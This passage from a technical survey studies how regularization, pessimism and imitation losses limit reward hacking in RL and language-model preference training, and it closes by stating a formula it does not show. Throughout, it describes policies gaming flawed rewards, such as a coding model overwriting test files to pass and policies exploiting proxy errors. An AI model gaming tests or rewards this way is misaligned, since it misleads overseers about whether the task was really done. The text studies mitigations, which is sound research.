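Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

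$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le 0$$

Here V is the total discounted reward or cost, r̃ is the possibly wrong reward in the data, and c is a cost of 1 for every state-action pair outside the data's support and 0 for all others. The proof works because a pessimistic algorithm must do well under every reward function that agrees with the dataset. Some of those functions heavily penalize everything outside the data's support, so the policy has to stay within it.

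Unlike cloning, the constraint covers the whole future. Li and colleagues used a small grid world where the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, and they ended each recording when it touched lava. A cloned policy copied the recorded moves, including the bad ones, and failed. PEVI avoided moves that led to the points where recordings had been cut off, and it reached the key with all three wrong rewards.

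Staying within the data produces good behavior only if the data have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. The data are positively biased to degree 1/ε if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem for the wrong reward has a true reward within about ε of the best possible. Their main theorem is that the learned policy's true reward then also falls short by at most ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data and a suitable increase in pessimism. In the extreme case, where all the data come from an optimal policy, a policy can stay within them only by acting optimally, so training on any reward produces optimal behavior.

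If no recorded attempt in the programming log overwrote the tests, the theorem's constraint rules out doing so, however much reward it would earn. If 500 attempts did, the constraint permits overwriting the tests, and the flawed reward favors it.

For the same reason, broader data can make a wrong reward more harmful. Adding expert recordings to the half-cheetah's medium data raised ATAC's score from 51 to 92 with the true reward, but the score with the negated reward stayed at 41. The difference between a right and a wrong reward grew from 10 points to about 50. The varied medium-replay data for the hopper had a similar effect. Li and colleagues conclude that collecting diverse data, which most RL researchers recommend, can hurt when the reward is poor.

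They also tested whether removing bad examples could replace a penalty for unsafe behavior. They took 16 datasets of simulated robots, deleted every step that violated a safety rule, and ran ATAC and PSPI unchanged. The results were comparable to those of specialized safe-RL methods, but ATAC stayed within the safety limit on only about half of the tasks and exceeded it almost sixfold on one. The theorem assumes that some safe policy stays within the remaining data, and deleting steps doesn't ensure that the algorithm will find one.

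These results should be treated with some caution as evidence about persistent imitation losses. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each combination of dataset and reward, by checking up to four settings against the true score. Designers who have only a flawed reward could not do this. The experiments also did not include TD3+BC, and ATAC's results may not carry over to it. With zero rewards, TD3+BC's normalization would divide by an average |Q| close to zero and magnify the critic's remaining errors. Finally, zero, random and negated rewards are flawed in a different way from an exploitable reward, which favors one specific unintended behavior that the data may or may not contain.

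### Why online training loses this protection

An offline algorithm trains on a fixed dataset, so an exploit missing from that dataset stays missing. Online RL adds the policy's own attempts to its data. Once a coding model overwrites a test file and passes, the data accurately record that this action earned a high reward, and pessimism about unfamiliar actions no longer applies to it. Li and colleagues note that online RL needs a reward that ranks policies correctly everywhere, while offline RL needs this only within the data.

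Methods that start offline and continue online often relax the regularization when online training begins. *Value Flows* (2025), for example, makes the policy's regularization adjustable during online training to avoid too much pessimism. New experience corrects estimation errors but not a flawed reward, and it gives the policy more opportunities to find the flaw.

The cloning term was originally meant to stop the policy from pursuing a critic's inflated estimates. That purpose matters even less for language models trained with GRPO, which has no critic. An imitation loss added to GRPO also doesn't confine the policy to the demonstrations, because a large enough reward outweighs it. An occupancy penalty such as POfD's is closer to the offline constraint, but a large enough reward outweighs it too.

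## When staying close to a reference policy guarantees better true reward

Online training lacks the protection of a fixed dataset, so designers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. One such penalty has a guarantee about the true reward, even though training never measures that reward. But the guarantee depends on a particular measure of distance from the reference policy, and an imitation loss does not keep that distance small.

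### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

In a traffic simulation where the proxy is average speed, the trained policy learned to stop a car on the on-ramp and leave it there. Cars behind it could no longer merge, so highway traffic sped up and the average rose, while the blocked drivers' commutes grew without limit. Human drivers almost never do this, so measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward on human driving could not reveal the problem.

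This definition of hacking is more lenient than one based on how often the model games. If a reference model solves 40% of its programming problems honestly, and a trained model solves 50% honestly and games another 30%, true reward has gone up, so no hacking has occurred under this definition. A guarantee against hacking therefore means that training does not lower true reward on average, but the policy may still game some problems.

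### The bound

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any policy π that stays within the reference policy's support,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

J is the average reward, R the true reward and R̃ the proxy. The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference, in units of σ_R, the true reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The first term in the brackets is the same quantity for the proxy, which designers can measure. The second is a deduction for distance. It uses the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures:

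$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

If the correlation r is 0.9, √(1 − r²) is about 0.44. If training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation and the divergence is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.44)/0.9, or about 0.63 standard deviations. For the same proxy gain, the bound reaches zero at a divergence of about 5.3. Beyond that, the true reward may have fallen or risen, because the formula gives only a lower limit.

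A divergence of 1 is the best case in this example, because the proxy gain in standard deviations cannot exceed the square root of the divergence. With a correlation of 0.5, this best case guarantees a gain in true reward of only 0.27, and the bound reaches zero at a divergence of 1.3.

Designers can maximize the lower bound directly by training on the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃√(1 − r²). The bound is zero for the reference policy, so the policy that maximizes it has a bound of at least zero and at least as much true reward as the reference. But that policy may not have more true reward than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy beats the reference on both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero.

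### Why the distance is chi-squared

The proof explains the choice of divergence. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them Z and Z̃. The difference e = Z̃ − rZ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the reference policy it averages zero and has variance 1 − r². When training changes how often the policy visits each state and action, the average of e can rise, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits by how much:

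$$\sum_{s,a} e\,(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\text{ref}}\,e^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}}$$

The first factor on the right is √(1 − r²) and the second is √χ².

A correlation limits only the variance of the error, so the error can still be huge for rare actions. At r = 0.9, it could be as large as 44 standard deviations for an action the reference policy takes once in 10,000 steps. A policy that takes that action in 1% of steps would gain about 0.43 standard deviations of unearned proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence of that policy is 0.98, so the bound deducts the same 0.43. Its reverse KL is only about 0.04, because KL grows with the logarithm of how much more often the policy takes an action, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. For an action that has become 1,000 times as common, the logarithm is only 6.9.

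In the earlier coding example, honest attempts pass 60% of the time, and the SFT model overwrites the tests in one of every 1,000 attempts. For that model, passing and correctness have a correlation of about 0.998, and the formula gives λ ≈ 0.032. Each extra percentage point of gaming then adds 0.004 to the reward and 0.01 to the penalty, so the optimal policy games no more than the SFT model does. With a reverse-KL penalty, even at the slightly larger weight of 0.04, the optimal policy gamed in 96% of attempts.

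However, designers have to know the correlation to set λ, and here it is below 1 only because the reference model occasionally games. If people checked 1,000 of the reference model's programs, there would be a 37% chance that none was gamed. They would then estimate the correlation as 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

### Actions and occupancy

Reference penalties usually compare the trained policy's action probabilities with the reference policy's in each state the trained policy reaches. Small differences can accumulate over many steps. If the reference policy leaves a safe state with probability 1% per step and the trained policy leaves it with probability 2%, the KL divergence between their action distributions in that state is only 0.004 nats, but the average stay there falls from 100 steps to 50.

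Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy can stay close to the reference in its actions while producing very different outcomes. In their simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy controlled insulin doses, and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty compares the glucose levels themselves. They also proved that no penalty from a broad family of action divergences, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in true reward in general, at any scale.

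For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of divergence are equal, because the response is the only action and the policy has no influence on which prompt it receives. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when developers train models over several turns or with tools.

### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate occupancy divergence by training a discriminator to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. They use this estimate to reduce the reward for states and actions that the policy visits much more often than the reference does. They call the method ORPO.

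The table shows the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | Action KL | Occupancy chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
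| Glucose control | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In glucose control, the action penalty prevented the disaster but did not improve on the reference policy at any weight. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, where the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits the political damage they cause, the occupancy penalty achieved only 11%.

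The first three environments also compare sequential and persistent training fairly directly. Their reference policies are clones of recorded behavior, and every run starts from the clone. The runs without a penalty are therefore sequential, and in all three environments they ended with far lower true reward than the clone. Laidlaw and colleagues had tuned the training settings so that hacking would occur without a penalty. The other runs keep a penalty for moving away from the clone, however, rather than a loss on the original recordings.

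In the language model experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The best chi-squared penalty was only slightly better than the best KL penalty, but chi-squared was easier to tune. It beat the reference at every weight tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. One of the five runs at the best KL weight still hacked the reward, and a separate AI judge preferred its answers to the SFT model's only 12% of the time. The judge preferred the answers from the five chi-squared runs 52% to 54% of the time.

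Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best weights, which designers normally can't do. In glucose control, state-action chi-squared weights between 0.005 and 0.025 gave good results, but 0.0025 gave −93 and 0.05 gave −113, both worse than the reference policy. A very strong penalty should hold the policy near the reference, so the result at 0.05 probably reflects errors in the discriminator or unstable training. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), instead trains the policy against an adversarially chosen reward and reports better worst-case performance and more stable results than ORPO.

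### The guarantee does not cover an imitation loss

An imitation loss minimizes the forward KL from the demonstrations, but a small forward KL does not imply a small chi-squared divergence, so the guarantee does not carry over to a persistent imitation loss. If the reference overwrites the tests once in a million attempts and the trained policy does so half the time, the forward KL is 0.69 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. At a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would have to rise by 218 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement in true reward.

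Even without a guarantee, a large enough weight on the imitation loss removes gaming from the one-prompt optimum. But designers would have to know the reward gap to choose that weight, just as they would need the correlation to use Laidlaw and colleagues' formula.

The usual reverse-KL penalty lacks the guarantee too, because reverse KL can be small when chi-squared divergence is very large. GRPO's penalty, which behaves like a forward KL, also lacks it. The discriminator that Damani and colleagues used on Countdown-Code is more like ORPO, but it does not estimate the chi-squared divergence.

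### When no weight allows the intended improvement

A policy that never improves on the reference satisfies the guarantee, but designers who use RL want more than that. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether an occupancy penalty could in principle favor the policy they wanted. In each of four small grid worlds they trained a safe policy in a version without the exploit, a gaming policy on the flawed reward, and an intended policy on the true reward. They then took the objective

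$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,D(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{safe}})$$

where J is the flawed reward, and looked for any positive λ that ranked the intended policy above both of the others.

The imitation weight λ must be small enough for the intended policy to beat the safe policy, and large enough for the intended policy to beat the gaming policy. Suppose the safe, intended and gaming policies get rewards of 10, 14 and 30, and the intended and gaming policies are at distances 2 and 3 from the safe policy. The intended policy beats the safe policy only if λ is below 2, and beats the gaming policy only if λ is above 16, so no weight works. If the gaming policy were at distance 12, any weight between 1.6 and 2 would work.

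The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. Opryshko and colleagues converted each agent's learned values into a policy in two ways, with a softmax and by taking the best action except for a 5% chance of a random one. They measured distance with both √χ² and KL.

| Grid world | Softmax, √χ² | Softmax, KL | Mostly best action, √χ² | Mostly best action, KL |
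|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should deliver diamonds, but a switch makes rocks worth ten times as much as diamonds under the flawed reward. No weight on staying close to the safe policy worked in any run. Legitimate improvement and gaming both required departing from the safe policy's usual behavior, and gaming yielded far more of the flawed reward.

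Opryshko and colleagues compared three fixed policies and did not train with the penalty, so some other policy might have scored well on both the penalized objective and the true reward. Their result is also compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, since a penalty weight that selects the safe policy does prevent hacking. The quality of the reference seems to matter a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues got excellent results in their own tomato-watering world, but their reference there was a policy trained on the true reward, with random actions added 10% of the time, so the best behavior was already close to the reference.

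Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties as a baseline in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. They similarly concluded that their reference policies were not good enough for any of the divergence penalties to work. One, for example, watered only some of the tomatoes.

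Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method uses the reference policy for comparison instead of as a constraint. An evaluator sees one attempt by the current policy and one by the reference and chooses the better one, and the method uses these choices to correct the proxy. This produced policies better than the reference in all four environments, and it also worked when the reference was a randomly initialized policy. The comparison with penalties is uneven because the method receives new information about the true reward. They also simulated the evaluator from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with human judgments.

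Opryshko and colleagues' alternative needs no reference policy. Whenever the agent gets a surprising reward, it trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both using the rewards and values it has learned so far, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. This came close to training on the true reward in all four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks. But it needs initial data free of gaming, and it fails if the agent has already learned to value the exploit.

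### Rare but enormous errors

Laidlaw and colleagues' examples show KL penalties working poorly in practice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for some rewards, a small KL divergence offers no protection. The paper writes the proxy as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, under the reference policy, the probability of an error above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference, while their true reward is no better than the reference's.

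For example, suppose the reference has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ of writing a response whose proxy reward is too high by a million. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 gains 10 in average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.0003 nats, and 99.999% of its responses are unchanged. If the probability of an error fell exponentially with its size, so that an error of a million had probability e^(−1,000,000), the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

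The theorem also applies to KL between occupancy measures, so replacing action distances with occupancy distances does not solve the problem. Chi-squared divergence works better, and is about 100 million for the policy in this example. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy gain is at most √χ² standard deviations, so a tiny chi-squared divergence rules out a large proxy gain if the proxy's variance under the reference is finite, as it is for many heavy-tailed distributions.

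This failure requires a reward that can be extremely large. It can't happen when the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. Capping other rewards would prevent it too, though Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can misrepresent the goal. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses. Their theorem shows only that such policies exist, and a model in training would be very unlikely to sample a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

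Kwa and colleagues tested two open language reward models for heavy-tailed rewards. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 in reward.

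When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the optimal policy under a reverse-KL penalty favors high quality as well as high error. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward then grows without limit as the penalty's weight shrinks, provided quality has no upper limit. But specification gaming violates the independence assumption. A program that overwrites its tests has a large error because it earns full proxy reward with no true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why other researchers have seen true reward fall under optimization even though reward models appear light-tailed.

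### What a learned imitator permits

These results take the reference policy as given, but in practice the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and its designers want the policy to stay close to the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that staying close to the imitator doesn't ensure staying close to the people. Suppose the demonstrators never overwrite tests and the imitator does so with probability 0.001. Imitation training has succeeded by the measure it minimizes, since the forward KL is only 0.001 nats. A policy that overwrites the tests 5% of the time has a reverse KL of only 0.15 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

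More careful imitation would not necessarily remove that small probability. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrators that fits the data and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, the imitator cannot be sure what the demonstrators would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.
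2. RL can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. The imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

For any hypothesis about the demonstrators, another makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts reward-maximizing actions. Both fit the data equally well. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy that follows it after the event then has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, no matter how long it continues. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this progress is extraordinarily slow.

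They tested parts of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher, and another wrote the student's replies. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive each reply sounded. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it either stopped the teacher from learning or became negligible once the teacher found a high-reward strategy. They therefore gave the teacher a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

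The teachers learned to say nothing, because a silent student received a neutral score of 0.5 and silence let the conversation fit in more replies. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, because once a conversation contained a few empty turns, the original model also assigned a higher probability to more of them. A language model judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Empty turns were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same limit on total KL, so a low average KL per token is not good evidence that a policy avoids this behavior.

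A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behavior with a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was further from the human data than from the model of that data. The experiment supports the claims that an imitator leaves room for simple, unhumanlike behavior and that RL finds it. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general, and it includes only six trained teachers, after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little.

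A persistent imitation loss doesn't rely on a frozen imitator's probabilities, but it gives no direct guidance in situations unlike any demonstration either.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators. If three hypotheses put the probability of overwriting the tests at 0, 1% and 2%, the imitator uses 0. For honest work they give 100%, 99% and 98%, so it uses 98% and asks a person for help in the remaining 2% of cases. As long as the true description of the demonstrators is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. Limiting a policy's KL divergence from this imitator is then at least as strict as setting the same limit on its divergence from the demonstrators, and the policy still cannot do anything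 they would never do.

In theory, the imitator needs less help over time, but nobody knows how to compute its need for help for a realistic model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of hypotheses. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could leave out the hypothesis that matters.

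## Supervised losses in preference-based training of language models

No program can test whether a chatbot's answer is helpful. Developers therefore train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. This proxy is flawed because the second model is trained on a limited number of human judgments, and those judgments can be wrong. Researchers have added supervised losses to this kind of training for several reasons, including to prevent specification gaming.

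### Learning a reward from comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a reward model learned to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. Its loss for one pair is

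$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. The function σ turns a difference in score into the probability that a person prefers the first response. A difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. In the last stage, PPO trained the fine-tuned model to raise this score.

The reward model predicted contractors' choices about 72% of the time if it had trained on their comparisons, and about 70% of the time if it had not. This is close to how often the contractors agreed with one another. But RL moves the policy toward responses unlike those in the comparisons. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared responses that a model wrote during RL with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, using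 a stronger reward model in place of human judgment. Their reward model picked the better response 75.9% of the time when the RL responses contained only tokens that its training data supported, and 58.1% of the time when they contained unsupported tokens. Guessing would have achieved 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training continued.

Researchers call the result overoptimization: the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls.

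### The pretraining loss in InstructGPT

RL made InstructGPT worse at some things GPT-3 could do, such as answering questions about a passage or translating from French. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a supervised loss on GPT-3's original training text and called the method PPO-ptx. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

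with β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. The first part is the usual reward with a reference penalty, and the second is the log-likelihood of pretraining text z. Training used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode, which doubled the training time. With only four, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run.

The table gives results for the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters and saw a few worked examples in each prompt.

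| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need arithmetic or counting | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining loss restored most of the lost performance, but a larger KL penalty did not. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL coefficient β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and used the original GPT model as the reference. SQuADv2 and DROP scores still did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. The researchers concluded that the pretraining data were critical. This makes sense because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the RL prompts, which were mostly requests from OpenAI's customers. A policy can stay close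 to its reference on those prompts while losing the ability to do tasks that customers rarely request.

Even with the pretraining loss, performance eventually declined. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

PPO-ptx is therefore good evidence about retained skills but much weaker evidence about gaming. The contractors liked its responses about as much as those of plain PPO, and slightly less for the larger models. The pretraining loss also could not replace the reference penalty. Even with that loss, contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with a penalty coefficient β of 0 or 2, and the best ratings came at about 0.01 to 0.02. These ratings are the closest thing in the experiment to a true reward. By that measure, a supervised loss strong enough to restore old skills did not by itself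 keep the responses good.

However, PPO-ptx imitates ordinary text from GPT-3's training set rather than demonstrations of good answers. Imitating that text can also bring back faults from earlier in training. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions likely to elicit common myths, the largest PPO model gave truthful and informative answers 75% of the time with the standard prompt, compared with 69% for the largest PPO-ptx model. For the smallest models, the figures were 52% and 29%. With a different prompt, the two larger PPO-ptx models did better than their PPO counterparts, so the disadvantage depends on the prompt.

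### How far a policy can go before quality falls

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step of many training runs, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, OpenAI) replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies on a small model's score and treated the gold score as the true reward. Every policy started from supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Most runs had no reference penalty, so they were sequential pipelines.

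The gold score rose at first and then fell. For RL, it closely followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain has vanished entirely at d = e^(a/b). In terms of KL, the best policy lies only about 14% of the way to the point where training has achieved nothing. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe. A policy five times larger reached its peak at almost the same KL.

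These curves also rule out the most benign kind of error. If the reward model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality on average, and quality would never fall. Quality did fall, so the errors must have had some other form, such as a dependence on the kind of response the policy learned to write.

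When the researchers varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, penalized policies had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. A plausible explanation is that the optimum under a KL penalty has, by construction, the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance. The researchers warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

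This seems to contradict InstructGPT, where a moderate penalty earned better ratings than none. But Ouyang and colleagues trained for a fixed number of episodes, and a penalty that acts like early stopping would help a run that otherwise goes on too long, though not developers who can already tell when to stop.

KL is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, reaches a given gold score at a much smaller KL than RL. Tests comparing an imitation loss with a reference penalty should therefore measure true reward at equal proxy reward or over whole training runs, not only at equal KL.

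Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, extend the curves by deriving a law that includes the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

### From an adversarial reward model to an SFT loss

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty, where the policy is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β). Solving this for the reward gives

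$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Z is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the reward model's loss takes their difference. What remains is a loss on the policy alone.

DPO can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve describes DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments stand in for the true reward. This happens partly because the loss depends only on how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred response becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely, the loss improves, and the freed probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

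Liu and colleagues, who gave the earlier example with three responses, address this by adding an SFT loss. They derive it from a form of the pessimism used in offline RL. Their policy has to do well against a reward model that an adversary chooses:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\ \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)-r(x,a_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+L_D(r)$$

Here a is the policy's response, a₀ comes from a baseline such as the preferred responses in the data, and L_D(r) is the reward model's loss on the comparisons. The baseline is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The adversary chooses r to make the policy look no better than the baseline, but contradicting the data increases L_D. In the three-response example, no comparison involves c, so the adversary can give c a very low score without increasing L_D.

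Solving a game like this for a language model looks impractical, but most of it can be done on paper. Under suitable conditions the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter. The best policy for any fixed reward model is then the exponential one above, and its penalized reward is β log Z. This leaves the adversary with

$$\min_r\ \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,a_0)\big]+L_D(r)$$

Substituting the expression for r turns the bracket into −β log π(a₀|x) plus a term that depends only on the reference, which training cannot change. L_D becomes the DPO loss. The final objective, regularized preference optimization (RPO), is

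$$L_{\text{RPO}}=\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a_0|x)\big]+L_{\text{DPO}}$$

The first term is an ordinary SFT loss on the baseline responses. Changing β in DPO affects only the size of each comparison's gradient, while adding the SFT loss also changes its direction.

### What the RPO theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's true reward approaches that of any policy the comparisons cover well, at a rate of 1/√N for N comparisons. The proof assumes that the set of possible reward models contains the true one and has a convexity property that allows the maximum and minimum to be exchanged. It also assumes that people's choices depend on the true reward through the function σ.

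The bound has large constants, including a factor of about 22,000 if rewards range from 0 to 5. With 60,000 comparisons and the other unknown factors set to 1, it limits the shortfall in reward to about 56, although the shortfall cannot exceed 5 anyway. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining the SFT loss than for its numerical guarantee.

The theory also sets both η and β roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so the weight on the SFT loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. As with pessimism in offline RL, shrinking the weight this way makes sense only if the reward is flawed because data is missing.

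If raters saw only whether a program passes its tests, they would prefer one that overwrites the tests to a genuine attempt that fails. The SFT loss, which trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, would then teach it to game the tests.

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters, with the preferred responses as the baseline and η = 0.005. The table compares RPO with DPO under otherwise identical settings.

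| Measure | DPO, first model | RPO, first model | DPO, second model | RPO, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate | 44% | 56% | 46% | 54% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

The gains are consistent but small. GPT-4 judged only 150 prompts for each head-to-head comparison, so the standard error is about 4 points and either result could be due to chance. The researchers also report that RPO kept the preferred responses more probable during training, which they interpret as less overoptimization. But the SFT loss directly raises those probabilities, so this result was almost certain. A stronger test would have tracked a separate true reward over training and checked whether RPO delayed or prevented its decline.

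### Matching the demonstrations' reward

Demonstrations can limit optimization without any imitation loss. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, score a demonstration y_d for each prompt with the reward model, and train the policy to earn the same score:

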